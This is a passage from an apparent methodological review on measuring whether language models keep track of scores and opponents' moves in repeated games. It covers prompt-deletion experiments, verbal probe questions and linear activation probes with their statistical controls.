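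The deletion was also incomplete. In half the runs, the models wrote short reflections on the game, typically that the opponent kept defecting, and the deletion left these in the prompt for later rounds. With reflections, cooperation fell by 9.3 points after the deletion and 7.8 in the control games. Without them, it fell by 0.8 points after the deletion and 2.9 in the control games. One would expect this pattern if the reflections revealed the deleted moves, although the differences are again small enough to be chance.

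A model's earlier replies can reveal moves even if nobody asked for reflections. A reply such as "I will defect again, since cooperating hurt me last time" shows that the opponent defected. To remove a move from a conversation, researchers therefore have to remove or rewrite any reply that depends on it, as well as the payoffs that identify it.

### Leaving the rounds in the conversation

Some experimenters don't write a list of past rounds. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, for example, the model received earlier turns as chat messages. Goodyear, Guo and Johari compared this approach with a list in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. For 40 rounds, they had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a road network where each route became slower as more drivers took it.

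One of the networks has two routes, and each costs a driver 210 plus 10 for every driver on it. If nine drivers take each route, no driver can gain by switching. GPT-4o came closer to this split when it was given a list than when the rounds were in the conversation. On average, about 40% of the drivers took the less crowded route with the list, compared with about 15% without it.

Their other network has a connecting road, which creates a third route. This route is the best choice whatever the other drivers do, so all 18 should take it. The next table shows how many did on average. *Regret* is how much a driver could have saved in that round by taking the best route.

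| Information about each past round | Conversation | List |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes and own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own route and own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes and own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own route and own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

People in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same network averaged 14.8.

Goodyear and colleagues call the list a summary, but it contains the results of every round and no totals, so the improvement can't come from giving the model totals it had failed to compute. The conversation also contains GPT-4o's earlier replies, with their step-by-step reasoning. The comparison can't show whether the model did better with the list because the prompt was shorter, because the results were all in one place, or because it no longer read its own earlier reasoning.

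Replacing payoffs with regrets in the prompt comes closer to testing computed state. Suppose that in the two-route network, 11 drivers took one route and 7 took the other. A driver on the crowded route had a cost of 320 but would have had a cost of 290 after switching, so the regret is 30. A driver who knows the cost formulas can work this out if the prompt lists everyone's routes. But even when GPT-4o had that list, replacing payoffs with regrets raised the number of drivers on the best route from 10.9 to 17.4, so it could use the comparison between routes much better when the prompt supplied it.

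This calculation covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can keep a running total over many. The word "regret" also makes it obvious that another route would have been better, which may have helped more than the arithmetic did.

### Supplying totals and averages

The best-known early experiment on supplying correct statistics used *bandit* problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of a reward. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 either a list of past choices and rewards or the number of tries and average reward for each option. In the harder version, the best of five options gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%.

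With a basic prompt and the raw list, GPT-4 stopped trying the best option early in more than 60% of runs and never returned to it. The only combination of model and prompt that worked well was GPT-4 with the averages, a hint to explore and an instruction to reason step by step. The same prompt failed with the raw list in place of the averages. The averages and counts contain everything about the past that matters in this problem, so GPT-4 could use these statistics but apparently didn't calculate them reliably from the list.

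These models are now very old, but the advantage of a summary hasn't disappeared. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) repeats the comparison with Qwen3-32B, which also did better overall with averages and counts than with the full list. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tests longer search tasks and periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, which can make models explore more widely and commit less quickly to a poor solution. But some of these summaries still list every past query in order and highlight the best result so far, so the gain may not come only from having less to calculate.

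In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding statistics made much less difference. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* presents the history of a ten-round game as a table or in sentences. Every version lists each round's moves and payoffs, and some add statistics, including both players' cumulative payoffs, how often each cooperated, and how often each pair of moves occurred. Each condition had 30 games. The table below shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, after adding the statistics. For programmed opponents, it gives the average absolute change across four opponents.

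| Model | Against a copy of itself: table | Against a copy of itself: sentences | Programmed opponents: table | Programmed opponents: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.3 | +1.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.7 | +2.3 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10.7 | +4.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

When the models played copies of themselves, only GPT-5.2's changes were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. Gemini's change of 10.7 points was not significant, because its games varied so much.

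The experiment doesn't show that these models had already worked out the totals. Past points are sunk in this game, so a good player would ignore the totals even if it couldn't have calculated them, whereas in a bandit problem the averages determine which option looks best. The cooperation rate also doesn't show whether a model played well, since cooperating is a mistake against an opponent that always defects. The experiment does suggest that models in ordinary games don't depend much on having the score added up for them.

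### Supplying the opponent's beliefs

Xie and colleagues supplied a quantity that determines the best choice. In their hide-and-seek game, each player wins or loses one point per round. Each programmed opponent estimates the probability *b* that the player will pick option 1, and uses it to set *q*, its own probability of picking option 1. The simplest opponent learns how often the player picks each option. More sophisticated ones model the player as also learning about them.

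If the player knows *b*, the choice is easy. An opponent who is hiding avoids the option it expects the player to pick, and an opponent who is seeking picks it. In both cases, the player should do the opposite of what the opponent expects.

The test used six recorded ten-round matches, with GPT-5.4 as seeker in three and hider in three. Leaving out the opening round of each match gave 54 decisions. GPT-5.4 saw the history but not the opponent's type or rules. Xie and colleagues also gave it a value for *b*, which was its own estimate, the true value, or a value from another match. GPT-5.4 then had to forecast the opponent's move and choose its own.

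Replacing GPT-5.4's own estimates with the true beliefs raised its share of best actions from 66.7% to 96.3% and cut the mean squared error of its forecasts of *q* from 0.043 to 0.015.

Values borrowed from other matches test whether the model uses the content of a belief or plays better simply because any stated belief makes it think about the opponent, in which case a wrong belief should help too. Xie and colleagues measured how many points GPT-5.4's choices lost on average compared with the best action. For example, a seeker who picks option 2 when the opponent has a 70% chance of picking option 1 loses 0.8 points. True beliefs reduced this loss by 0.30 points per decision compared with borrowed ones (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.39), and by 0.19 compared with GPT-5.4's own estimates (0.11 to 0.27). So GPT-5.4 used the content of the belief, and its own estimates were better than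 borrowed values but much worse than the true values.

Asking GPT-5.4 to report *b* first brought no reliable gain in the larger set of 24 matches. Its forecast error was 0.064 without the report and 0.059 with it. The reported beliefs had an error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 GPT-5.4 would have had by always answering 50%. In a smaller test with six matches, Xie and colleagues also let it keep its earlier reports from round to round, with mixed results.

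GPT-5.4 could update beliefs when it knew how. Given the opponent's exact rules and its own written record of the opponent's previous state, it forecast *q* to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions. So its difficulty was working out from the moves what kind of opponent it faced and what that opponent believed. The histories contain more of this information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor trained on other matches against these opponents had a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations, although that training gave it an advantage.

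These results don't show that GPT-5.4 can't keep score. The rules for scoring are in the prompt, while the rules behind the opponent's beliefs were not. The task is much more like identifying an opponent's strategy than adding up payoffs. It also used recorded matches, so GPT-5.4's choices couldn't affect the opponent's later moves.

### What else changes with the prompt

Language models can react strongly to changes that carry no information. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* gives each model a short description of its goals and style of play. Changing this description from a paragraph to a bulleted list, with nearly the same words, reduced cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 from 98.2% to 23.0%. Adding statistics never changed its cooperation by close to that much. A researcher who rewrites part of a prompt while removing the history could therefore mistake an effect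 of the wording for an effect of the missing rounds.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how easily the effect of the history gets mixed up with the effect of the instructions. In one condition, the model plays the same opponent throughout and sees the history. In the other, its opponents change, and it sees no history specific to the current one. But the instructions also tell the model that its opponents will change, which is a good reason to play differently even with a perfect memory. Isolating the effect of the history would require removing it without changing the instructions.

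Removing text can also give a model a kind of prompt it hasn't learned to handle. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast opponents' moves from the history and a description of the opponent's type and settings. Without the description, its error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained one copy further with the description always present, and another with the description missing from half the examples. When they tested both without it, the second copy's error was 32% lower than the first's. The second copy may have learned to infer more from the opponent's moves, or just become used to shorter prompts. Either way, the original increase in error overstated how much the model needed the description.

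Information deleted from the prompt can still be available elsewhere. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which candidates to test next. The experiment removed past results from the agent's prompt but left them available through a statistical tool. The agent became much more likely to choose candidates with uncertain outcomes, with no statistically clear change in performance. Researchers should therefore measure both choices and performance, since a model's choices can change a lot without its performance getting worse.

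The best control for a running score would resemble the borrowed beliefs in hide-and-seek. Every prompt would contain the full list of rounds and the sentence "You have … points", but the number would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a model sees ten rounds totalling 20 points and the sentence "You have 19 points", and must choose between the 2 certain points and the coin flip. It should flip the coin if it relies on the sentence, and take the certain points if it adds up the rounds itself. Swapping the two numbers would reverse both predictions, so a model that simply prefers one of the options couldn't be mistaken for one that keeps score.

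## Asking the model about the game

If a model plays better once the prompt includes its score, that is only indirect evidence that it couldn't work out the score. A more direct test is to pause the game and ask the model for its score. Researchers can put this kind of question, called a *verbal probe*, to any language model. Most questions about a game have one correct answer, but there is no single correct way to play because, as Fontana and colleagues point out, almost any sequence of cooperation and defection is plausible.

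### Writing the questions

It helps to ask several questions about the same history, from least to most demanding. These questions are for the player in the ten-round game above.

| Question | Correct answer | Telling errors |
|---|---|---|
| What do you get if you cooperate and the opponent defects? | 0 | 5, the opponent's payoff |
| What did the opponent do in round 6? | Defect | Cooperate, its move in rounds 5 and 7 |
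| How many times have you cooperated? | 6 | 4, the number of defections |
| How many points do you have? | 20 | 25, the opponent's total; 8, the total for the last five rounds |

A model that gets only the last two questions wrong has read the rules and the moves but hasn't combined them correctly. If it also gets the first question wrong, its wrong total is weak evidence that it can't add, because it may have added the wrong payoffs.

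A good question makes a likely mistake produce a wrong answer. "How many times has the opponent cooperated?" is a poor question here because the opponent cooperated five times and defected five times, so a model that counted the wrong move would still give the right answer.

A single wrong answer can have several explanations. A total of 17 might mean that the model left out round 10, but it could also have left out round 1, 4 or 7, since all four were worth 3 points. To find out whether a model adds up only the recent rounds, researchers can change the early ones. If both players had defected in rounds 1 to 5, the player would have 13 points instead of 20. A model that gives the same total for both histories isn't using those rounds.

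Accuracy is also hard to compare between questions. A model that guesses will get about half the questions about single moves right, but will almost never get the exact total. Giving credit for near misses can reward a model that ignores the game. If both players choose at random, a model that always answers "22" after ten rounds will be within 6 points of the true total about 70% of the time.

### Questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma

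Fontana and colleagues introduced their questions to check and improve their prompt. The questions covered the rules, particular rounds, and counts and totals. They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against a random opponent. In round 50, for example, they asked about the moves and points in each of the 49 earlier rounds.

With the final prompt, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. But that prompt included the counts and totals, so even the questions about total payoff required only copying. Only Llama 2 was tested with the earlier prompt, which lacked the totals, so the high scores of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 don't show that those models could add up payoffs.

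Their example prompt also shows that a question about totals can be ambiguous. The game has reached round 7, but the prompt lists only rounds 2 to 6, so the 7 points it gives player A "in total" leave out round 1. A model that answers "7" has read the prompt correctly but may have the wrong score for the whole game.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues later used questions like these to choose which models would play a coordination game (*Indirect tipping*, 2026). This is sensible, but it means the published results come only from models that could answer the questions.

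In *The Agent's Dilemma*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, Cremonini scored different abilities separately. GPT-4o-mini and Ministral-8B played games of 10 or 20 rounds in which the payoffs were years in prison. After each round, Cremonini asked the model about the partner's next move, the number of rounds so far, the longest and shortest possible prison sentences in a round, and the total sentence so far. The prompt contained the history of moves. Cremonini tested a plain model, a model that could call a tool for advice, and a pair of models that discussed each answer. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over GPT-4o-mini and Ministral-8B.

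| Question | What it tests | Plain model | With tool | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's next move | Prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Rounds so far | Immediate information | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Longest sentence | Memory of the initial prompt | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Shortest sentence | Memory of the initial prompt | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Total sentence so far | Arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

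The plain models almost always reported the number of rounds played correctly, which the prompt gave them, but got their total prison sentence right less than half the time. Accuracy on the total varied with the opponent. GPT-4o-mini was almost always right against opponents that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, and almost always wrong against one that always defected. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the models could look things up but not add.

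GPT-4o-mini's play probably explains much of this difference. It never defected against a cooperative opponent, so it received the same prison sentence in every round of those games. Depending on the version of the game, this was 0, 5 or 10 years, so it could get the total with one multiplication or answer zero. Against constant defection, it usually began by cooperating and later defected, so it had to add up different sentences. The model with the tool may have done better on totals for a similar reason. It nearly always followed the tool's advice, which made its games more repetitive. To compare two models fairly, researchers should ask both about the same recorded histories.

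### Accuracy after more updates

A repeated game gets longer while its rules stay the same, so researchers can use it to measure how quickly a model's answers get worse as events accumulate. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured this with tasks that are not games. In one, three people repeatedly swap what they are holding, and the model has to say what one of them holds at the end. In another, somebody presses switches that turn lights on or off, and the model has to say whether a particular light is on.

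An object's location can depend on a whole chain of swaps, while a light's state depends only on the last press of a switch that controls it, so the model needs to retrieve only that press and the switch's effect. The table shows accuracy after different numbers of updates, with 50 test cases for each.

| Model | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps | 1 press | 2 presses | 5 presses | 10 presses |
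|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

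After five updates, Llama 3 70B did no better than guessing on the swaps but still got 88% of the lights right. One would expect this of a model that can find the relevant event but can't keep updating a state. GPT-4o had little trouble with either task.

A running score, which doesn't depend on order, is probably easier to track than swaps. Rezaee and colleagues also tested a version in which people stand on a line and either swap places or move a stated number of steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better with the steps than with the swaps. They often collected all of one person's movements and added them in a single calculation, such as 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. They could do the same with a list of payoffs.

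### Newer models

Newer models may not fail where Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 did. When reasoning models are allowed to reason before answering, it now takes much longer histories to produce many errors. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what a slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and the output limit cut off nine of its other replies. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt gave the final state instead, so they understood the questions but couldn't reliably reconstruct the state from the log.

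Adding up thirty payoffs is much easier than that, so a frontier model that reasons first would very likely give its running score in a repeated game correctly. None of the experiments described here tested this without printing the score in the prompt.

It's less clear what these models can do without written reasoning. In *Think Fast* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on problems that required it to follow five or six steps without writing them out. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measured how many identical items 205 models could count before they were usually wrong. The median was 50, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317, far more than the number of rounds in most experiments.

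However, counting cooperations means picking them out from the defections. When six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters had to count one kind of item in a mixed sequence and answer immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even for counts they handled well in uniform sequences.

The same paper also comes closest to testing tracked against computed state in newer models. It gave 33 models a history of swaps among four objects and asked where the objects had ended up. At the history length where a model began to fail, its answers were no better than chance, although it could still report the last swap and use the current state if the prompt supplied it. Of the 13 models that could be tested with and without reasoning, 12 handled longer histories with it, and the median increase was 4.6-fold.

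Researchers could add the same controls to a game. Besides "How many points do you have?", they could ask "What was your opponent's last move?" and "You had 20 points after round 10 and got 3 in round 11. How many do you have now?" If a model gets both controls right but can't give its total from the list of rounds, the difficulty is in combining the rounds.

### How the way of asking changes the answer

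**Before and after reasoning.** Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked their 14-billion-parameter model which of five opponents it faced, both before it wrote any reasoning and after it finished. Average accuracy across the opponents rose from 30% to 56%. It rose from 2% to 88% for the opponent that always cooperated, but only from 49% to 51% for tit-for-tat. Any description of what this model knows about its opponent should therefore include when it was asked.

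A model may reason in its reply even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. When Rezaee and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts without an instruction to reason, its replies still tended to be longer for more swaps (a correlation of 0.85). It was probably working through the swaps in text, so its near-perfect scores don't show that it could track them without writing out the steps. To test that, researchers have to restrict the reply to the answer itself.

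**Free text or token probabilities.** Tirapongprasert and colleagues listed the five opponents as lettered options and read the probability that the model assigned to each letter, instead of having it write an answer. This method distinguishes a model that gives an answer 51% probability from one that gives it 99%, and it avoids misreading a written reply. But the results can reflect a habit of choosing one option. Before reasoning, the model recognized the always-defect opponent 91% of the time, but almost never recognized the one that always cooperated or the one that flipped a coin. A model that favored "always defect" whatever the history would produce a similar pattern. Researchers should therefore also check how often a model gives each answer when it's wrong.

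A list of options can also hide the kind of mistake a model makes. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about preferences that a user had changed during a conversation, using both free-text and multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, but 82% of its wrong free-text answers gave outdated preferences, compared with 29% of its wrong multiple-choice answers. For a running score, a free-text answer can reveal a total that fits only the last five rounds, even if nobody thought to offer it as an option. Some free-text replies don't answer the question, though. Cremonini counted these separately, and they made up 24% of the discussing models' replies about their total sentence.

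If a model states its score before choosing a move, and the answer stays in the conversation, the model can then look up the score, so the question changes the game it was meant to measure. Cremonini expected that questions between rounds might improve later decisions. Asking after the move avoids influencing that move, but the model may then fit its answer to what it has just done, for example by describing the opponent as hostile to justify a defection.

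A better solution is to copy the prompt, ask the question in the copy, and keep the answer out of the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this with five commercial models in a ten-round game. Six players contributed to a shared pool and risked losing their remaining money if the pool fell short of 120 units. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of two strategies would earn more on average.

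The models were not asked how much was in the pool, though the prompt never stated it and they had to add up everyone's contributions to know. When the other players followed fixed rules, two of the five models kept contributing after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it. These two may have lost count, or they may have known the total and contributed anyway. Asking about the pool in a separate copy at that moment would help to tell which.

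### What the answers leave open

Even in a separate copy, a question can prompt a calculation that the model would not have made while playing. A player in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma does not need to know its score, but answering "How many points do you have?" requires working it out. Tang and colleagues found that models gather the relevant events only once a question makes clear what is needed, which suggests that this is a real problem. A correct total therefore shows that the model can compute its score when asked, but not that it had done so when it chose its move.

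Answers a model gives after written reasoning are especially weak evidence about what it had worked out beforehand, because it can go back to the history and start again. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* demonstrates this with Gemma 4 26B. Replacing some of the model's activations with those from a different history of swaps made it more likely to give the answer for that history. With reasoning turned on, the model went back to the written history, and the effect disappeared in 38 of 39 cases.

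A model can also answer correctly about a fact and fail to act on it. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), models correctly answered questions about all 374 situations in which the experiment had edited a fact. But in matched cases where the edit should have changed the model's next action, the action changed only 22% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the model may have misunderstood the question or may contain the right information without using it in its reply. Guo and colleagues could often recover the correct value from the activations of models that had just given an outdated one.

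## Decoding individual past moves from activations

When a model gives the wrong answer to "What did the opponent do in round 6?", information about the move may never have reached the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply, or it may have been there without affecting the answer. Researchers can train a linear probe on the model's activations to tell these cases apart. Unlike a question, a probe can't prompt the model to calculate something new.

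### Training a probe and testing it fairly

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations before round 11 reveal the opponent's move in round 6. They generate a few thousand games with varied moves and give the model the round 11 prompt from each. At one layer, they save the vector **h** for the last token before the model's action. In the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied, this vector contains 5,120 numbers. The probe estimates the probability that the opponent defected in round 6 as

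*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

where **w** has one weight for each number in **h**, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and *b* so that *p* is high for games in which the opponent defected and low for the others. If there are more than two possible answers, the probe computes a score for each one, **Wh** + **b**, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Sobotka and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the probe linear. First, a more complex probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading what the model has already computed. Second, apart from a rescaling step, every part of a transformer that reads this vector begins by applying a linear map to it, so the model's next step can easily use whatever a linear probe finds.

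A probe's accuracy on the games used to train it means very little. A probe with 5,120 weights can almost always fit 100 training games perfectly, even if the labels are random. Sobotka and colleagues therefore divided 4,000 games into 2,600 for training, 600 for choosing settings such as the layer, and 800 for the final test.

Choosing the layer on the test games would overstate the probe's accuracy. With 100 test games, a useless probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a model has 32 layers and the errors at each layer are independent, the best of 32 useless probes will average about 60%. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but not zero. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing the layer entirely within the training data. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models represent who wrote a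 text, uses a layer two thirds of the way through the network whenever it compares models.

All prompts from the same game also have to go in either the training set or the test set. Suppose researchers save activations before every round from 10 to 30 and probe all of them for the opponent's move in round 6. Each game then supplies 21 prompts with the same correct answer. If they split the prompts at random, nearly every test prompt will come from a game that also appears in the training set. The probe could then identify the game, for instance by its payoffs, and repeat the answer it learned for that game without decoding the move.

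If the opponent cooperated in round 6 in 90% of the games, a probe that always predicts cooperation will be right 90% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the probe's accuracy on the games in which the opponent cooperated and its accuracy on the games in which the opponent defected. This probe gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

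### Ruling out other explanations

A probe can do better than always guessing the most common answer and still not be evidence about the model, because the wording of the prompt may reveal the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence only if it also beats a classifier trained on counts of words and word pairs in the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that for Gemma-3-12B, a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The probe may therefore have relied largely on the wording of the replies.

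When the prompt lists the moves, a text classifier that reads the list in order can get every move right, so no probe can beat it. A classifier that only counts words is still a useful control. Word counts give the number of times the opponent defected but not the rounds, and that number may be enough to predict single moves quite well.

Another worry is that a powerful probe could learn almost any task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict either these random labels or each word's part of speech.

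| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the neural network could also learn most of the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*.

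Their control works because the same words appear in the training and test texts, so a probe can memorize a word's label and reuse it. Shuffling labels between games is a different check. A probe can't learn anything from the shuffled training games that helps it predict labels in new games, so even a very powerful probe should score 50%. If it scores higher, and all the prompts from one game share a shuffled label, prompts from the same game are probably in both the training and test sets.

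*Refit the Probe* (2026) runs this check on small models that track whether a count is odd or even. With labels shuffled between whole sequences, average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with at least 99.97% with the real labels.

A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would assign a random label to each pattern of the opponent's recent moves, such as the last three, since these patterns recur in new games. Accuracy on this control would depend on the activations as well as the probe, because *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when an untrained model replaces the trained one.

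An untrained model, with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, is a useful control. If a probe works just as well on it, training isn't what made the information available. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained one for every molecular property tested. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probe scores did not reflect what training achieved.

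*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends comparing the trained model with several randomized versions. If the trained model gives a better result than each of 20 randomized versions, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

If the prompt lists the past moves, even an untrained model's activations should contain information about them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, both before and after training. Changing the opponent's move in round 6 changes the prompt and therefore this vector, so some function could in principle recover the move from it. The proof doesn't cover models with quantized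 (rounded) weights, but Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector.

Finding some probe that can recover a listed move is therefore not very informative. The result is more informative if the probe is linear, needs few examples, or does much better on the trained model than on an untrained one.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions 31.85% of the time, while a probe that could combine activations from many tokens did so 87.98% of the time. If a linear probe at the last token can't recover a move, the move may still be available at another token or in a nonlinear form.

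### Past moves in Llama 3.1 70B

Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games. They also decoded the opponent's strategy and type, but their result on single past moves comes from Llama 3.1 70B.

In the repeated games, two players choose between actions A and B, with payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 10. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, whatever the other player does. For the experiments on the opponent's strategy, a program also generated the earlier moves that the prompt attributed to the model. This helps with probing because the model's own past choices then can't reveal what the opponent did. The prompt lists every past round, and the model is asked to reply with a single letter.

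Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on activations from round 15 to recover the opponent's move in each earlier round, repeating the training ten times. The first and latest moves were the easiest to extract, with the probe becoming nearly perfect after only about 20 epochs (passes through the training games). Moves in the middle of the game were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues compare this to how people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best.

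Difficulty here is the number of epochs a probe needed to reach 80% accuracy on validation games. This measures how quickly a probe can learn to read a move, not how much information about the move the activations contain. A middle move could take five times as many epochs as the first move and still end up just as decodable.

If a linear probe minimizes squared error by gradient descent with step size η, the remaining error along a direction in which the activations have variance λ is proportional to (1 − ηλ)^*t* after *t* steps. The probe therefore learns to decode a move faster the more that move changes the activations. This is only a rough guide, because Sobotka and colleagues used a different loss and a more elaborate training method.

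It does fit another finding from the same paper, though. Among the directions in which Llama's activations varied most at round 15, the opponent's first move lined up with more prominent ones than the opponent's type did. The first move was still a large part of what distinguished one game's activations from another's.

The number of epochs also depends on the training settings. With 2,600 training games, one epoch is 82 updates to the probe if each update uses 32 games, but only 21 if each uses 128. It is reasonable to compare epoch counts between rounds if the settings stay the same, but a count such as 20 epochs is hard to interpret without knowing those settings.

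*Description length* is less sensitive to how long a probe trains. It is the number of bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the activations. The sender encodes the first small block of answers at one bit each (for two equally likely moves), trains a probe on that block, uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and so on. Moves that a probe can learn from a few games take fewer bits. Sobotka and colleagues calculated description length for the opponent's type but not for single moves.

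The 80% threshold is also less demanding than it sounds, because an opponent's moves in one game resemble each other. In the experiments on the opponent's strategy, the opponent's probability of choosing A was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the same was true here, one could predict any of the opponent's 14 earlier moves better than chance from the other 13.

| What the predictor knows | Best possible accuracy |
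|---|---|
| Nothing about the game | 50% |
| One of the opponent's other moves | 67% |
| All 13 other moves | 73% |
| How often the opponent chose A in the 14 rounds | 77% |
| The move itself | 100% |

A probe that used only the opponent's overall move frequency would therefore come close to the 80% threshold for every round. Frequency can't explain near-perfect accuracy on the first and latest moves, so those probes did decode individual moves. For the middle rounds, reaching 80% is much weaker evidence of this. If the opponent flipped a fair coin, the other 13 moves wouldn't help predict a given move, and the overall frequency would give only about 60% accuracy.

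It's also unclear whether round 1 is easy to decode because it was played first or because it is listed first. Researchers could test this by leaving out the first few rounds, as the prompts of Tirapongprasert and colleagues do late in a game. If round 5 becomes easy to decode once it is listed first, the cause is its position in the text. Reversing the list would be a weaker test. Even if round 1 stayed easy to decode and the middle rounds stayed hard, the reason could be that round 1 was now next to the question.

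Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this pattern by cooperating early, defecting in the middle and cooperating again at the end. That would work only if the model also gives little weight to the middle rounds when choosing its moves, which a probe can't show. Sobotka and colleagues don't report a random-label or untrained-model control for these probes. An untrained-model control would be especially useful because it would show whether the first and latest moves are decoded more accurately because of training or because of the architecture.

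### A perfect score on easy histories

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, report what looks like a much stronger result. They trained a probe to read the opponent's history from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it had a balanced accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. They mainly study what makes models cooperate, which they test by changing activations directly.

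Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used 50 pairs of Prisoner's Dilemma prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In one prompt of each pair, both players had always defected. In the other, the opponent had always cooperated. The probe only had to tell these two kinds of history apart, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that they are perfectly separable by construction.

In a ten-round history of this kind, the opponent cooperates either 0 or 10 times, so any single move or the total number of cooperations gives the answer. Counting how often the word "Cooperate" appears in the list would also work. The perfect score therefore shows that the activations contain something about the opponent's behavior, but not that they distinguish one round from another. It is also consistent with the difficulty of decoding middle moves in Llama 3.1 70B, because here the last move reveals all the others.

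A harder test would use histories that differ only in the order of the opponent's moves. In the ten-round game used in earlier sections, the opponent cooperated in round 5 and defected in round 6, while the player defected in both. Swapping the opponent's two moves leaves both players' scores, their cooperation counts, and the opponent's last move unchanged. A probe that distinguishes the two versions on new games must be using information about those particular rounds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't test mixed histories.

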